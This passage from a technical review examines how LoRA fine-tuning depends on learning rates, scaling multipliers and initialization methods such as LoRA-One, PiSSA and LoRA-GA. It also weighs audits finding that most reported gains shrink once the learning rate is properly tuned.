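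The paper reports accuracy gains of 1 to 2% and training up to twice as fast, with larger gains on harder tasks. Separate rates added about 1.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, for Llama-7b trained on instructions. On MultiNLI, which is easy for that model, equal rates were nearly the best choice. The smaller ratio for the standard start suggests that LoRA+ has less to correct there. Balzano and colleagues also found that separate rates sped up convergence when fine-tuning BERT, and they describe a later method, LoRA-RITE, that balances the two matrices adaptively rather than by a fixed ratio.

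### Starting with both matrices random

Another remedy is to start B, as well as A, with random entries. From the standard start, the output changes by order η²n once η is well above 1/n, because A and B both have to grow. A learning rate ten times too low therefore makes the change a hundred times smaller. If B starts with random entries of size 1/√n, training A changes the output by about η√n straight away, and the same error in the learning rate makes the change only ten times smaller.

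*Beyond Zero Initialization* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of argument to recommend starting both matrices at random values of equal variance. Its exact exponents are less reliable, because the proof treats the n random terms in A₀Z as if they all had the same sign, which makes A₀Z too large by a factor of √n. The argument that a non-zero B softens the effect of a low learning rate still holds when this error is corrected.

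With a non-zero start, the product BA changes the network before training begins. One can subtract this starting product from the pretrained weights, but then several adapters can share one copy of those weights only if they all use the same starting values. Li and colleagues tested whether the subtraction is necessary on T5-Base, a language model of width 768, with r = 16 and s = 1. Skipping it made no visible difference until the entries of A and B were about eight times their usual size. A rough calculation gives a similar threshold. If the layer's inputs have entries of size one, the starting product at the usual size adds noise of about √(16/768) = 0.14 to each output. At eight times that size, the noise is 64 times as large, or about 9, because both factors grow.

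With subtraction, the non-zero start improved T5-Base's accuracy by up to 10% at low learning rates and by about 1% near the best rate. In one run at a rate of 0.0000003, it nearly halved the number of steps needed. Llama 3-8B gained more on commonsense and arithmetic questions, but again mostly at low rates. The method therefore helps mainly when the rate is badly chosen. Li and colleagues argue that low rates are common even in well-tuned runs, because most schedules reduce the rate as training goes on. They also suggest that this robustness to the learning rate helps explain why starts built from pretrained weights or gradients succeed, since these usually make both matrices non-zero.

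### The multiplier at high rank

All of these arguments assume a fixed rank, but users often change it, which also changes the usual multiplier s = alpha/r. Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, argues that dividing by r slows learning at high ranks and proposes s = alpha/√r instead, a variant called rank-stabilised LoRA.

The average first step of plain gradient descent is proportional to s²r. With s = alpha/r, the step shrinks as 1/r, so rank 2048 learns 512 times more slowly than rank 4. With s = alpha/√r, the speed does not depend on the rank. Kalajdzievski proves that, in the limit of high rank, only this scaling keeps both the adapter's outputs and the gradients passed back through it from exploding or vanishing.

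In the main experiment, Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20,000 instructions at ranks from 4 to 2,048. All ranks ended at about the same loss with s = alpha/r, but higher ranks did better with s = alpha/√r. A test with another model, GPT-J, on school mathematics gave the same pattern. Hu and colleagues had found that rank 64 did no better than rank 4, and Kalajdzievski suggests that the usual multiplier may have misled them into concluding that very low ranks suffice.

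The evidence for this is weaker than the theorem, because the theorem covers plain gradient descent but the Llama experiment used AdamW at one default learning rate, 0.00005. Gradients became much smaller at high rank with s = alpha/r, but the size of AdamW's steps depends little on the size of the gradient. The layers' average output size looked stable with both multipliers.

Kalajdzievski checked whether a higher learning rate could replace a higher rank. The best rank-4 run with the usual multiplier, s = alpha/r, reached a perplexity of 1.863 (lower is better), against 1.836 for rank 2048 with s = alpha/√r at the default learning rate. This suggests that the extra rank helps, but showing that the usual multiplier prevents high ranks from helping would require tuning the learning rate for rank 2048 with s = alpha/r as well.

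### Learning rates across ranks

*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) repeats the width analysis with n and r both growing, again for one example, one trained layer and simplified Adam. It calls the resulting rules Maximal-Update Adaptation because they give the largest learning rate that keeps the change in the output at order one.

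From the standard start, the output changes at each step by the larger of ηsr and η²srn. The factor r appears because the steps in B line up with the signs of AZ, so the r terms add up without cancelling. From the reversed start with s = 1, the change is of order ηn as long as η is no larger than 1/r. B's r random entries of size 1/√r add up to about one, so the rank drops out. Full fine-tuning also changes the output by about ηn, because each output is a sum of n inputs and every weight moves by η. Setting each change to order one gives these rules:

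| Method | Multiplier s | Learning rate | Size of AZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard start | 1 | n^(−1/2) r^(−1/2) | n^(1/2) r^(−1/2) |
| Standard start | 1/√r | n^(−1/2) r^(−1/4) | n^(1/2) r^(−1/4) |
| Standard start | 1/r | n^(−1/2) | n^(1/2) |
| Reversed start | 1 | n^(−1) | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | n^(−1) | – |

With the standard start and s = 1, for instance, quadrupling the rank requires halving the learning rate.

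The rules also help explain Kalajdzievski's results. Under plain gradient descent, s = alpha/√r keeps the speed of learning constant across ranks, but under Adam, s = alpha/r lets one learning rate work for all ranks. In the Llama experiment, the ranks may therefore have performed similarly with s = alpha/r because the default rate was too low for all of them. The rank-4 runs fit this explanation, since their best learning rate was 0.0005, ten times the default.

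Chen and colleagues also conclude that, from the standard start, A contributes little at high rank and LoRA behaves as if A were a fixed random projection. Their formulas do not support this when r is much smaller than n. With s = 1, n = 4096 and r = 16, AZ starts at about one and training raises it to order √(4096/16) = 16, so most of AZ comes from what A has learned. From the reversed start, however, the formulas imply that B stays nearly fixed unless r is close to n.

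Chen and colleagues tested the rules on five language and vision models, trying learning rates a factor of two apart, and also ran tests with reinforcement learning and image generation. With the standard start and s = 1, the best rate generally fell as the rank rose. In the two cases where the theory predicts no dependence on rank, the best rates for different ranks usually differed by at most a factor of two. With the standard start and s = 1/r, training Llama-3.2-1B diverged at a rate slightly above the best one. The reversed start tolerated overly high rates better, probably because AZ stays small.

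The best rate for the reversed start with s = 1 also matched the best rate for full fine-tuning on most models. On RoBERTa-large, the best rate for full fine-tuning was slightly lower, perhaps because training also changed a new output layer. One can therefore search for a learning rate with LoRA and then use it for full fine-tuning. Searching with LoRA saves memory, since full fine-tuning needed more than twice as much GPU memory as even rank-256 LoRA in the reinforcement learning test. The theory makes this transfer plausible but does not guarantee it. The two best rates must scale with the same power of n to match across widths, but their unknown constants could still differ, and only the experiments show that they are often close.

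The reversed start therefore makes it easier to find a learning rate. This does not contradict Hayou and colleagues' 2024 advice against using that start, because a rate that is easy to find and transfer may not give the most accurate LoRA model.

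## Starting from informed directions instead of random ones

LoRA normally starts A with random directions unrelated to the new task, so training has to turn A towards useful ones. The gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix, computed once before training, already contains information about the useful directions, so several methods use it to set A and B. *LoRA-One*, by Yuanhe Zhang, Fanghui Liu and Yudong Chen, gives the most complete theory of this kind of initialization.

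### How random factors turn towards the first gradient

Zhang, Liu and Chen first study a single linear layer. The correct outputs come from the weights W₀ + D, where D is an unknown matrix of rank k. The entries of the input are uncorrelated and have variance one. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over the N training inputs. If the loss is half the average squared error, the full gradient at the pretrained weights is

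G = −DC.

Later in training, with s = 1, the full gradient is (BA − D)C, so each step changes B by

η(D − BA)CAᵀ.

The columns of this change are combinations of the columns of D and B. Since B starts at zero, its columns stay within the span of D's columns. G's columns have the same span, because C is invertible when there are enough varied inputs. B therefore uses only the k output directions that the task needs, from the first step onwards.

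A has more to do, because its random entries point in all n input directions. While BA is small, t steps multiply the part of A along G's i-th right singular vector by about

½[(1 + ησᵢ)ᵗ + (1 − ησᵢ)ᵗ],

where σᵢ is the matching singular value of G. This is the step-by-step version of the hyperbolic growth in the scalar model. As in the model of Xu and colleagues, A aligns because the k parts with nonzero σᵢ outgrow the other n − k, which keep their random starting values.

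Zhang, Liu and Chen prove that, for r ≥ 2k, the sine of the largest angle between A's top k input directions and G's falls to about θ after roughly

ln(√n/θ) / ln(1 + ησₖ)

steps. The starting scale ε must be no larger than

(θ/(24√n))^(3σ₁/(2σₖ)) √(σ₁/(27n)).

With n = 4096, θ = 0.1 and all k singular values equal to 1, this limit is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. The usual start has ε near 0.009, which is too large for the theorem to apply. Measurements suggest that A turns anyway. When Zhang, Liu and Chen fine-tuned T5-Base on MRPC, the sine fell from about 1 to between 0.2 and 0.4. In simulations of the linear model, a smaller ε gave closer alignment and a lower error after 1,500 steps.

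A random start therefore uses training steps for alignment and leaves random parts in A that B later multiplies. Xu and colleagues' spectral start avoids both problems, but it needs the singular directions of the unknown change. The first gradient gives an estimate of them.

### A start that is already a gradient step

The negative gradient −G has the singular value decomposition σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …. *LoRA-One* initializes the i-th column of B to √(γσᵢ)uᵢ and the i-th row of A to √(γσᵢ)vᵢᵀ, for i up to r. The product B₀A₀ is then γ times the best rank-r approximation of −G, so LoRA starts where one step of full fine-tuning with learning rate γ would end if the update were reduced to rank r.

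In the linear model with γ = 1 and r ≥ k, nothing is lost in the compression and B₀A₀ = DC. Measuring matrices by their largest singular value, the remaining error is

‖B₀A₀ − D‖ = ‖D(C − I)‖ ≤ ‖C − I‖ δ₁,

where δ₁ ≥ … ≥ δₖ are the nonzero singular values of D. Let κ = δ₁/δₖ be the condition number of D. If ‖C − I‖ is at most 1/(2κ), the error is at most half of δₖ, so the start has found even the weakest direction.

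Meeting this condition takes a lot of data. For 100,000 Gaussian inputs with 4,096 entries each, ‖C − I‖ is about 0.45, which meets the condition only if κ is below about 1.1. For κ = 10, about 6.7 million inputs would be needed. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the starting point may work well with fewer inputs.

The model is also very favourable to a gradient-based start. When C is close to I, one step of full fine-tuning with learning rate 1 nearly solves the task, so a start that copies this step leaves little for further training to do.

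A second theorem covers a layer of ReLU units with Gaussian inputs. Each unit is active on about half the inputs, so −G is close to D/2 and the right choice is γ = 2. The theorem assumes that r equals k and that D is small compared with the pretrained weights.

### Uneven changes and preconditioning

After this start, gradient descent in the linear model converges at a steady rate, but the guaranteed rate is slow when the singular values of D are uneven. Each step multiplies the bound on the error by

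1 − ηδₖ/(64κ),

and the proof requires η ≤ 1/(128κδ₁). The number of steps therefore grows as κ³. For κ = 10, halving the bound takes about 5.7 million steps. The scalar model of growth, in which the strongest direction limits the learning rate, suggests a milder dependence, in proportion to κ. The cube probably comes from the proof, but uneven targets do slow gradient descent.

Preconditioning removes the dependence. It multiplies B's gradient by (AAᵀ)⁻¹ and A's gradient by (BᵀB)⁻¹. If Gₜ is the full gradient at the current weights, training B then changes the weight matrix by

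−ηGₜAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A.

Unlike the AᵀA in ordinary LoRA, the matrix Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A is an exact projection onto the span of A's rows, so the model learns weak and strong directions at the same speed. Zhang, Liu and Chen prove that the error bound in the linear model is then multiplied by 1 − η/2 at every step. At η = 0.4, the bound halves about every three steps regardless of κ, although a larger κ still requires more training examples.

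For the ReLU layer, they prove convergence only with preconditioning, and the factor is 1 − η/4. In the theorem, they describe the smallest permitted η as a small constant, but the inequalities in the proof hold only for η above about 0.8.

The method they recommend for language models uses ordinary AdamW without preconditioning. In their tests on SST-2 film reviews, preconditioning made little difference at a well-chosen learning rate, but it made training faster and more reliable when the rate was too high or too low.

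### Results on language models

In practice, *LoRA-One* estimates the gradient from only eight examples. It also divides that gradient's singular values by the largest one, so the user controls the size of the starting update.

Zhang, Liu and Chen first tested how much a single low-rank step achieves before any further training. On QNLI, the step raised T5-Base's accuracy from 49.3% to 76.3%, about 60% of the gain from ordinary LoRA training, which reached 93.0%. A gradient from eight examples therefore contains information about QNLI, though on SST-2 the step barely changed accuracy.

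They conclude that one step can be enough for small datasets, because it scored 69.22% on CoLA and 68.38% on MRPC, where ordinary LoRA scored 72.84% and 68.38%. These scores are much weaker evidence than they look. In MRPC's validation set, 279 of the 408 pairs are paraphrases, which is 68.38%. In CoLA's, 721 of the 1,043 sentences are acceptable, which is 69.13%. A model that gives the same answer every time gets these scores. The single step had probably taught the model nothing useful about paraphrases, and neither had ordinary LoRA. (The *LoRA-One* conference slides give a higher figure for the single step on CoLA, 73.00%.)

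The table shows accuracy in percent after one pass through the training data at rank 8, with the learning rate tuned for each method.

| Task | Training examples | LoRA | Preconditioned LoRA, standard start | LoRA-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 85.9 |
| QNLI | 105,000 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.5 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 72.8 | 79.6 | 82.0 |
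| MRPC | 3,700 | 68.4 | 83.9 | 87.8 |

The informed start gains about half a point on the large datasets and 9 to 19 points on the small ones. With 32 examples per step, one pass through MRPC takes about 115 steps, so a slow method has no time to catch up. Preconditioning from a random start gives roughly three quarters of that gain on both small datasets. Much of the informed start's advantage on small datasets therefore seems to come from faster training, which a better optimiser can also provide.

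Zhang, Liu and Chen also fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on 100,000 examples each of mathematics and programming, and on a set of general instructions. The informed start gave higher accuracy than ordinary LoRA on all three tests: 60.4% against 59.3% on GSM8K (school mathematics), 47.2% against 45.7% on MMLU, and 28.7% against 25.9% on HumanEval (programming). It added about three minutes to runs of three to six hours. It also added a setting for the size of the starting update, which differed between tasks.

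The best evidence that a random start limits the final result as well as the speed of training comes from a longer run on all 395,000 mathematics problems. After one pass, the informed start led ordinary LoRA on GSM8K by 57.5% to 55.2%. After four passes, the gap had doubled, to 63.8% against 58.9%. But ordinary LoRA scored higher, at 59.3%, in the shorter experiment, after one pass through about a quarter of the data. The longer run's baseline, whose scores came from earlier work, is therefore probably not the best that ordinary LoRA can do.

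### Keeping the pretrained model unchanged

*LoRA-One* lets its start change the model, since the change is meant to be an improvement. Most other informed starts cancel it by training

W = W₀ − sB₀A₀ + sBA.

At the first step BA = B₀A₀, so W = W₀ exactly.

PiSSA, which Meng and co-authors introduced in 2024, takes its directions from the pretrained matrix. If W₀ has singular values wᵢ with singular vectors pᵢ and qᵢ, the columns of B start at √wᵢ pᵢ and the rows of A at √wᵢ qᵢᵀ, for the r largest wᵢ. With s = 1, LoRA trains the strongest part of W₀ directly and freezes the remainder. MiLoRA, by Wang and co-authors, instead uses the r smallest singular values, which leaves the strongest part frozen. Neither method uses information about the new task to choose its directions. Xu and colleagues' two-coordinate example shows that the strongest pretrained direction can be irrelevant to that task,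 even though the usual argument for PiSSA is that the strongest directions hold the model's most important features.

The subtraction also changes which updates LoRA can reach. To reach W₀ + D with s = 1, the product BA must equal D + B₀A₀. If D has rank k, this sum can have rank k + r, so a rank-r product may be unable to match it even when r ≥ k. In exchange, the total change BA − B₀A₀ can have rank up to 2r. If only one update solves the task, subtracting B₀A₀ can make it unreachable, but several experiments suggest that many different updates work, in which case the restriction may do little harm.

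### Copying the first full step

LoRA-GA, which Wang, Yu and Li proposed in 2024, chooses A and B so that LoRA's first step resembles that of full fine-tuning as closely as possible. Apart from scale factors, the rows of A start at the first r right singular vectors of G, and the columns of B start at the *next* r left singular vectors, numbers r + 1 to 2r. To first order in η, the first step changes the weights by

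−η(GA₀ᵀA₀ + B₀B₀ᵀG).

The first term keeps the r strongest parts of G and the second keeps the next r. Their sum is the best rank-2r approximation of G, which is the closest match possible because each term can have rank at most r. Using the leading directions for both factors would count the same r parts twice.

Zhang, Liu and Chen raise three objections to LoRA-GA's starting point. First, training from the standard start keeps B within the leading output directions of G, but LoRA-GA starts B outside them, where it may get stuck. Second, subtracting B₀A₀ means LoRA has to fit D + B₀A₀ instead of D. Third, the match to the full gradient omits a term in η², so it holds only for very small steps.

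Their first objection is less convincing than the second, because the first step from LoRA-GA's start already moves B towards the leading output directions. B's gradient there is GA₀ᵀ, whose columns are those directions multiplied by their singular values. The shifted target better explains the result of their simulation, which used a 100 by 100 matrix D of rank 4 and r = 8. Although LoRA had twice the rank it needed, LoRA-GA failed to reach the exact solution, while training from LoRA-One's start came far closer. B₀A₀ pairs each input direction with an output direction that does not belong to it, so LoRA has to use part of its rank to reproduce a product unrelated to the task.

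On Llama 2-7B, Zhang, Liu and Chen found that LoRA-GA did worse than ordinary LoRA on GSM8K and MMLU and slightly better on HumanEval. Other researchers have found that LoRA-GA does far better than ordinary LoRA on the same model, which suggests that something besides the starting directions affects these comparisons.

### Better directions or larger updates?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation*, argue that informed starts help mainly because they make the weight updates larger. They first show that, under Adam, the weight matrix follows the same path if one multiplies A's starting values and learning rate by the same number and divides the multiplier s by it. This is exact apart from rounding and Adam's small stabilising constant. The size of the starting values, the learning rate and s are therefore partly interchangeable.

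They then model how fast the update grows by treating the full gradient as random noise of constant size. If the entries of A and B start with variances a² and b², the average squared entry of the weight change grows at a rate proportional to

r(na⁴ + mb⁴).

In the same units, the squared update grows at rate 1 under full fine-tuning. Under ordinary LoRA, which starts with a² = 1/n and b = 0, the rate is r/n, or 1/256 for n = 4096 and r = 16. Under PiSSA on a square matrix, it is 2rw²/n, where w is the average of the r largest singular values of W₀. This is 2w² times the rate for ordinary LoRA, or 50 times if w is 5. MiLoRA uses the smallest singular values, so its updates can grow more slowly than ordinary LoRA's.

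The noise assumption is crude, since gradients in successful training point in similar directions over many steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran a more useful experimental test. They replaced each method's starting directions with fixed sine waves, which depend on neither the weights nor the task, and matched the size of the starting product. The table gives average scores for Llama 2-7B over two mathematics tests, two programming tests and two ranks. CorDA is another initialization that uses task data.

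| Start | Original directions | Sine waves of matching size |
|---|---|---|
| MiLoRA | 21.1 | 21.2 |
| PiSSA | 25.0 | 24.3 |
| CorDA | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| LoRA-GA | 27.4 | 23.6 |

Ordinary LoRA averaged 21.8 on the same tests. The sine waves keep about three quarters of PiSSA's advantage, so most of that advantage does seem to come from size. But of the two starts that use task data, LoRA-GA keeps only about a third of its advantage and CorDA keeps none.

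Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge LoRA-GA as an exception but say that it fits their principle, because its directions make the gradients of A and B as large as possible. In saying this, they give up much of their original claim. If the size of the gradients depends on choosing the right directions, a larger initialization in arbitrary directions cannot replace them.

All of these runs used a learning rate of 0.00002, which favours any start that speeds up training. Ordinary LoRA at rank 16 scored 31.5% on GSM8K, and LoRA-GA scored 45.7%. Zhang, Liu and Chen obtained 59.3% with ordinary LoRA on the same model at rank 8, also after one pass through 100,000 examples of the same mathematics data. They used a learning rate ten times higher, a larger multiplier and smaller batches. Better settings for the random start made more difference than any of the informed starts, so it is unclear how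 much of the reported gains would remain after careful tuning.

### Estimating the needed change

More recently, researchers have questioned whether the raw gradient is the right source of informed directions. In *LoRA-DA*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) choose the starting directions that minimise the expected squared distance between the trained weights and the weights that are right for the task. They derive this rule for the case where A stays frozen at its initial value and only B is trained, then use the same starting point for ordinary LoRA.

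Suppose one considers adding a unit vector v to the rows of A. This lets B learn Dv, the part of the needed change along v, which removes ‖Dv‖² from the squared error. But B has to learn it from N examples, and the randomness of the sample adds an error of vᵀVv/N. Here V measures how uncertain the weights are, and comes from the inverse of the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to each combination of weights. The best r perpendicular directions are those with the largest total of

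‖Dv‖² − vᵀVv/N.

For example, if ‖Dv‖² is 0.04 and vᵀVv is 100, the direction is worth including only when N is above 2,500. With less data, including it in LoRA would add more error from noise than it removes. The gradient-based initializations do not account for this noise.

The rule requires D, which is unknown. Zhang, Chu and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the negative gradient by the inverse Fisher information. The linear model shows why this can be better than using the gradient alone. In that model −G = DC, so the negative gradient equals D only if C = I, whereas −GC⁻¹ = D for any invertible C. C ≈ I requires the vectors inside transformers to be roughly uncorrelated and equally spread, and Zhang, Chu and colleagues cite evidence that they are far from this. Their derivation also relies on a strong assumption, that the distance from W₀ to the right weights is at most of order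 1/√N, about the size of the sampling error.

The two estimates can rank directions in opposite orders. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated inputs with variances 100 and 1, and the task requires changing their weights by 0.1 and 1. The gradient is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second, so a rank-one start based on the gradient uses the first input. A start based on distance in weights uses the second, whose weight must change ten times as much. But leaving out either change would add the same squared error to the predictions (0.1² × 100 = 1² × 1), so neither the raw gradient nor the distance in weights ranks these directions correctly if the aim is accurate predictions.

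## Whether the starting point still matters once the learning rate is tuned

Informed starts often beat ordinary LoRA when both use the same learning rate, but researchers disagree about why. Some argue that better starting directions lead training to a better solution. Others argue that an informed start mainly lowers the learning rate at which training works best, so that a comparison at a single low rate favours it and ordinary LoRA catches up once its own rate is tuned. Several large experiments in 2026 tested this second explanation.

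### An audit of 64 papers and a new search

In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined 64 papers that each proposed a variant of LoRA and compared it with the original on text-generating language models. They counted the learning rate as tuned only if a paper tried at least three values for ordinary LoRA. Of the 64 papers, 46 did not tune it, including those that introduced PiSSA, MiLoRA and LoRA-GA. Only one paper tuned the learning rate, tuned the batch size and compared ranks. *LoRA-One* did the first two.

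Lee and colleagues then ran their own hyperparameter search on ten methods. One was ordinary LoRA, and five others differ from it in their starting values: PiSSA, MiLoRA, LoRA-GA, the start with both matrices random, and OLoRA, which builds its factors from a QR decomposition of the pretrained matrix. DoRA, GraLoRA and RandLoRA change the form of the update, and LoFT changes the optimiser. The models were Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and the tasks were mathematics, programming, commonsense questions and following instructions. They tried four learning rates in each factor of ten and, for some models, also varied the rank from 4 to 256 and the batch size from 16 to 512.

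On mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B at rank 128, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 percentage points of each other. PiSSA's best learning rate was 0.00002, a tenth of ordinary LoRA's. All ten methods also reached about 37% on commonsense questions with Gemma-3-1B.

The other main comparisons covered only LoRA, DoRA, PiSSA, MiLoRA and the variant that starts with both matrices random. The gap between the best and worst methods was 0.52 points for Gemma-3-1B on mathematics, 0.43 for Llama-2-7B on mathematics and 1.75 on programming, and 1.81 for Llama-2-13B on mathematics. The instruction-following test compared only LoRA and DoRA, which start from the same A and B, so it can't show whether the starting point matters.

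Ordinary LoRA scored highest of the five on mathematics with Llama-2-7B but lowest on programming. It also scored lowest on mathematics with Gemma, 0.52 points below the version that starts with both matrices random. That gap is about one standard error, given the variation over three runs. The Llama results come from single runs, and the programming score averages two tests, one of which, HumanEval, has only 164 problems. Six more correct answers on HumanEval could produce the 1.75-point gap in programming.

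### How one learning rate can mislead

The table shows accuracy in percent for Gemma-3-1B on mathematics, at rank 128 and batch size 16.

| Start | 0.00002 | 0.00006 | 0.00011 | 0.0002 | 0.00036 | 0.00063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (LoRA) | 11.16 | 15.48 | 18.43 | 20.00 | 19.93 | 17.99 |
| Both matrices random | 12.10 | 16.73 | 18.38 | 20.39 | 20.55 | 18.34 |
| MiLoRA | 13.77 | 18.45 | 20.04 | 20.63 | 19.40 | 15.72 |
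| PiSSA | 16.10 | 19.90 | 20.61 | 19.09 | 16.10 | 13.25 |

Tuning the learning rate removes most of the lead that PiSSA has over LoRA at a low rate. At a learning rate of 0.00002, PiSSA scores 16.10 and LoRA 11.16. At 0.00063, LoRA leads by almost five points. With each method at its best rate, PiSSA scores 20.61 and LoRA 20.00. Tuning the batch size as well shrinks the gap to 0.22 points.

Zhang, Li and colleagues used the low rate throughout their sine-wave experiment on Llama 2-7B. For the same model, Lee and colleagues found that PiSSA scored 29.84% and LoRA 22.69% at that rate, with rank 128 and batch size 128. At the best rates, LoRA was slightly ahead, with 35.66% to PiSSA's 35.31%. The sine-wave experiment therefore shows what speeds up training at a low learning rate, but it may not show what improves a well-tuned run.

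### Curvature at the starting point

Lee and colleagues attribute the differences in the best learning rate to the curvature of the loss. The largest eigenvalue λ of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the trainable parameters, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. In that direction, the loss near its minimum is about ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. Training in that direction is fastest at η = 1/λ and diverges above 2/λ, so a starting point with a larger λ should need a lower learning rate.

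They estimated λ at the starting point from 500 mathematics problems, separately for the A and B of each adapted matrix. For the query matrices of Qwen3-0.6B, they compared each starting point with ordinary LoRA.

| Start | Largest eigenvalue | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both matrices random | about 2 times higher | 1.8 times lower |
| MiLoRA | about 2 times higher | 3.2 times lower |
| PiSSA | about 10 times higher | 10 times lower |
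| OLoRA and LoRA-GA | up to 100 times higher | about 18 times lower |

Much of the difference in curvature probably comes from the size of the starting factors. Near the standard start, the loss depends on B mainly through the product BA₀. If A₀ is c times larger, the same change in B moves the weights c times as far, so the curvature along B is c² times larger. The rows of A₀ have squared length 1/3 in the standard start, while in PiSSA their squared lengths are the leading singular values of W₀. If these are about 5, this part of the curvature is about 15 times larger for PiSSA, assuming the loss is equally sensitive to the directions the two starts use.

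The curvature account predicts the order of the best rates better than their values. On Gemma-3-1B and Llama-2-7B, PiSSA also starts with much higher curvature than LoRA, but its best rate is only about half of LoRA's. The optimiser may be one reason, because the limit of 2/λ applies to plain gradient descent and all these runs used AdamW, whose early steps have about the same size however large the gradient is. With AdamW, making A₀ c times larger makes the first change in the weights c times larger, so the best rate should fall by a factor of about c, which is the square root of the rise in curvature. For LoRA-GA, the best rate would then be up to 10 times lower than LoRA's, which is somewhat closer to the observed 18 times than the 100 times implied by the 2/λ limit. For PiSSA, it would be about 3 times lower, between the 10 times observed on Qwen and the 2 times on the other models.

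Two other results in the same experiments don't fit the simple version of the account. The curvature at the start does not depend on the batch size, but LoRA's best learning rate on Gemma rose from 0.0002 to 0.0011 as the batch size grew from 16 to 128. If high curvature makes training diverge, PiSSA should also have diverged at lower rates than LoRA. But on Llama-2-7B, at a rate of 0.0011, rank 128 and batch size 128, LoRA collapsed to 0% on mathematics while PiSSA scored 27.83%.

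Lee and Lee (2026) raise a related objection in *Beware of the Batch Size*, that a measurement at the starting point cannot capture how the curvature changes during training, and that rules derived for stochastic gradient descent do not carry over reliably to Adam. The estimate may still help to choose where to begin a search, since it takes only about ten minutes per layer on one GPU.

### Other searches

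Two further studies reach similar conclusions about ordinary LoRA. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 variants in more than 3,000 experiments. For mathematics, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B at rank 8, with eight learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001. At the lowest rate, LoRA-GA scored 64.06% on GSM8K and ordinary LoRA scored 52.82%. With each method at its best rate, ordinary LoRA scored 75.51%, and the top variant, LoRA+, beat it by 0.08 points, or one problem out of 1,319. LoRA+ changes the learning rates of A and B instead of their starting values.

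He and colleagues attribute LoRA-GA's early lead to initial gradients about 100 times larger than LoRA's, an advantage that a higher learning rate can also provide. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on nine language tasks, the variants that change LoRA's starting values again did better than LoRA at low learning rates, but none clearly outperformed it when each method used its best rate.

Only RaSA had a clearly higher peak on those tasks, averaging 81.37 against LoRA's 79.66. RaSA shares some of its directions among all layers, which gives each matrix a higher-rank update for about the same number of trained parameters. This gain therefore came from changing which updates are possible, though He and colleagues used only one random seed and reported the best test result from ten passes through the data.

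Lee and Lee varied the batch size and retuned the learning rate for each one. They trained Llama-2-7B at rank 128 on 100,000 mathematics examples, with three seeds. PiSSA did better than MiLoRA with large batches and worse with small ones, so each method did better at the batch size used in the paper that introduced it. Ordinary LoRA had the highest score overall. Changing the batch size could change accuracy by more than ten points.

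The two teams disagree about whether the learning rate or the batch size matters more. Lee and colleagues point out that tuning only the batch size for PiSSA on Gemma, at a learning rate of 0.00002, gives at most 16.1%, while tuning only the learning rate gives about 20.6% at any batch size from 16 to 128. Lee and Lee reply that a good learning rate cannot make up for a bad batch size. They can both be right, because the first result covers moderate batches, and in Lee and colleagues' experiments the best scores of LoRA and PiSSA fell once the batch size reached 256.

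Large batches also mean fewer steps. One pass through 100,000 examples takes 6,250 steps at batch size 16 and about 195 at batch size 512. When Lee and Lee fixed the number of steps at 200, larger batches improved accuracy up to a point, so part of the harm from large batches in their main experiment came from too few updates. PiSSA may therefore outperform MiLoRA with large batches because it learns faster.

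### What the searches leave open

Lee and colleagues did not test LoRA-One, which they acknowledge gained about two points on Llama in a comparison that tuned the learning rate. Unlike the five alternative starting points they tested, LoRA-One does not begin at the pretrained model, so their results do not show whether its initial gradient step leads to a better solution.

They did not test the reversed start either, so it is still unclear whether that start was less accurate on MultiNLI in Hayou and colleagues' experiments because their search did not include low enough learning rates.

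The small differences between the starting points in the search appear to depend on the rank. The table shows PiSSA's best mathematics score minus LoRA's, in percentage points.

| Model | r = 8 | r = 32 | r = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.54 | – | −0.17 |
| Llama-2-7B | −1.03 | −0.31 | −0.08 |

Gemma-3-1B showed the same trend, with PiSSA up to 1.67 points behind at ranks of 32 or less and 0.33 points ahead at rank 256. Each difference is small, but chance is a less likely explanation because three models agree. The trend may arise because PiSSA's starting point restricts the weight change. While the changes in A and B are small, every part of the weight change must read from or write to one of the r strongest directions of W₀, and this restriction loosens as r grows.

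Starting with both matrices random gave different results on different models. It beat the standard start by 0.3 to 0.8 points on mathematics with Llama-2-7B at all three ranks, but it was 0.3 to 0.4 points behind with Qwen.

Even if an informed start doesn't lead to a better solution, it could still be useful by making training faster or less sensitive to a badly chosen learning rate. The evidence on speed is mixed. Lee and colleagues trained Gemma on sets of 5,000 to 395,000 examples, and the methods they compared performed similarly at every size once the learning rate was tuned. The smallest set gives only about 78 steps, so the benefit of a faster start should have been clearest there. He and colleagues found that LoRA fell from 72.71% to 65.28% at batch size 256 while LoRA-GA held up well, but they kept the learning rate at 0.00005, half of LoRA's best rate at batch size 64.

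PiSSA mostly shifts the range of good learning rates, but it may also widen it a little. On Gemma, Lee and colleagues used a threshold of 18.5%, about 90% of the best score. At each of the three batch sizes, PiSSA reached this threshold at one more learning rate than LoRA did. Neighbouring rates differ by a factor of 1.8, so the gain is modest. Someone who can do only one run would get much of the same benefit from a better default rate for LoRA.

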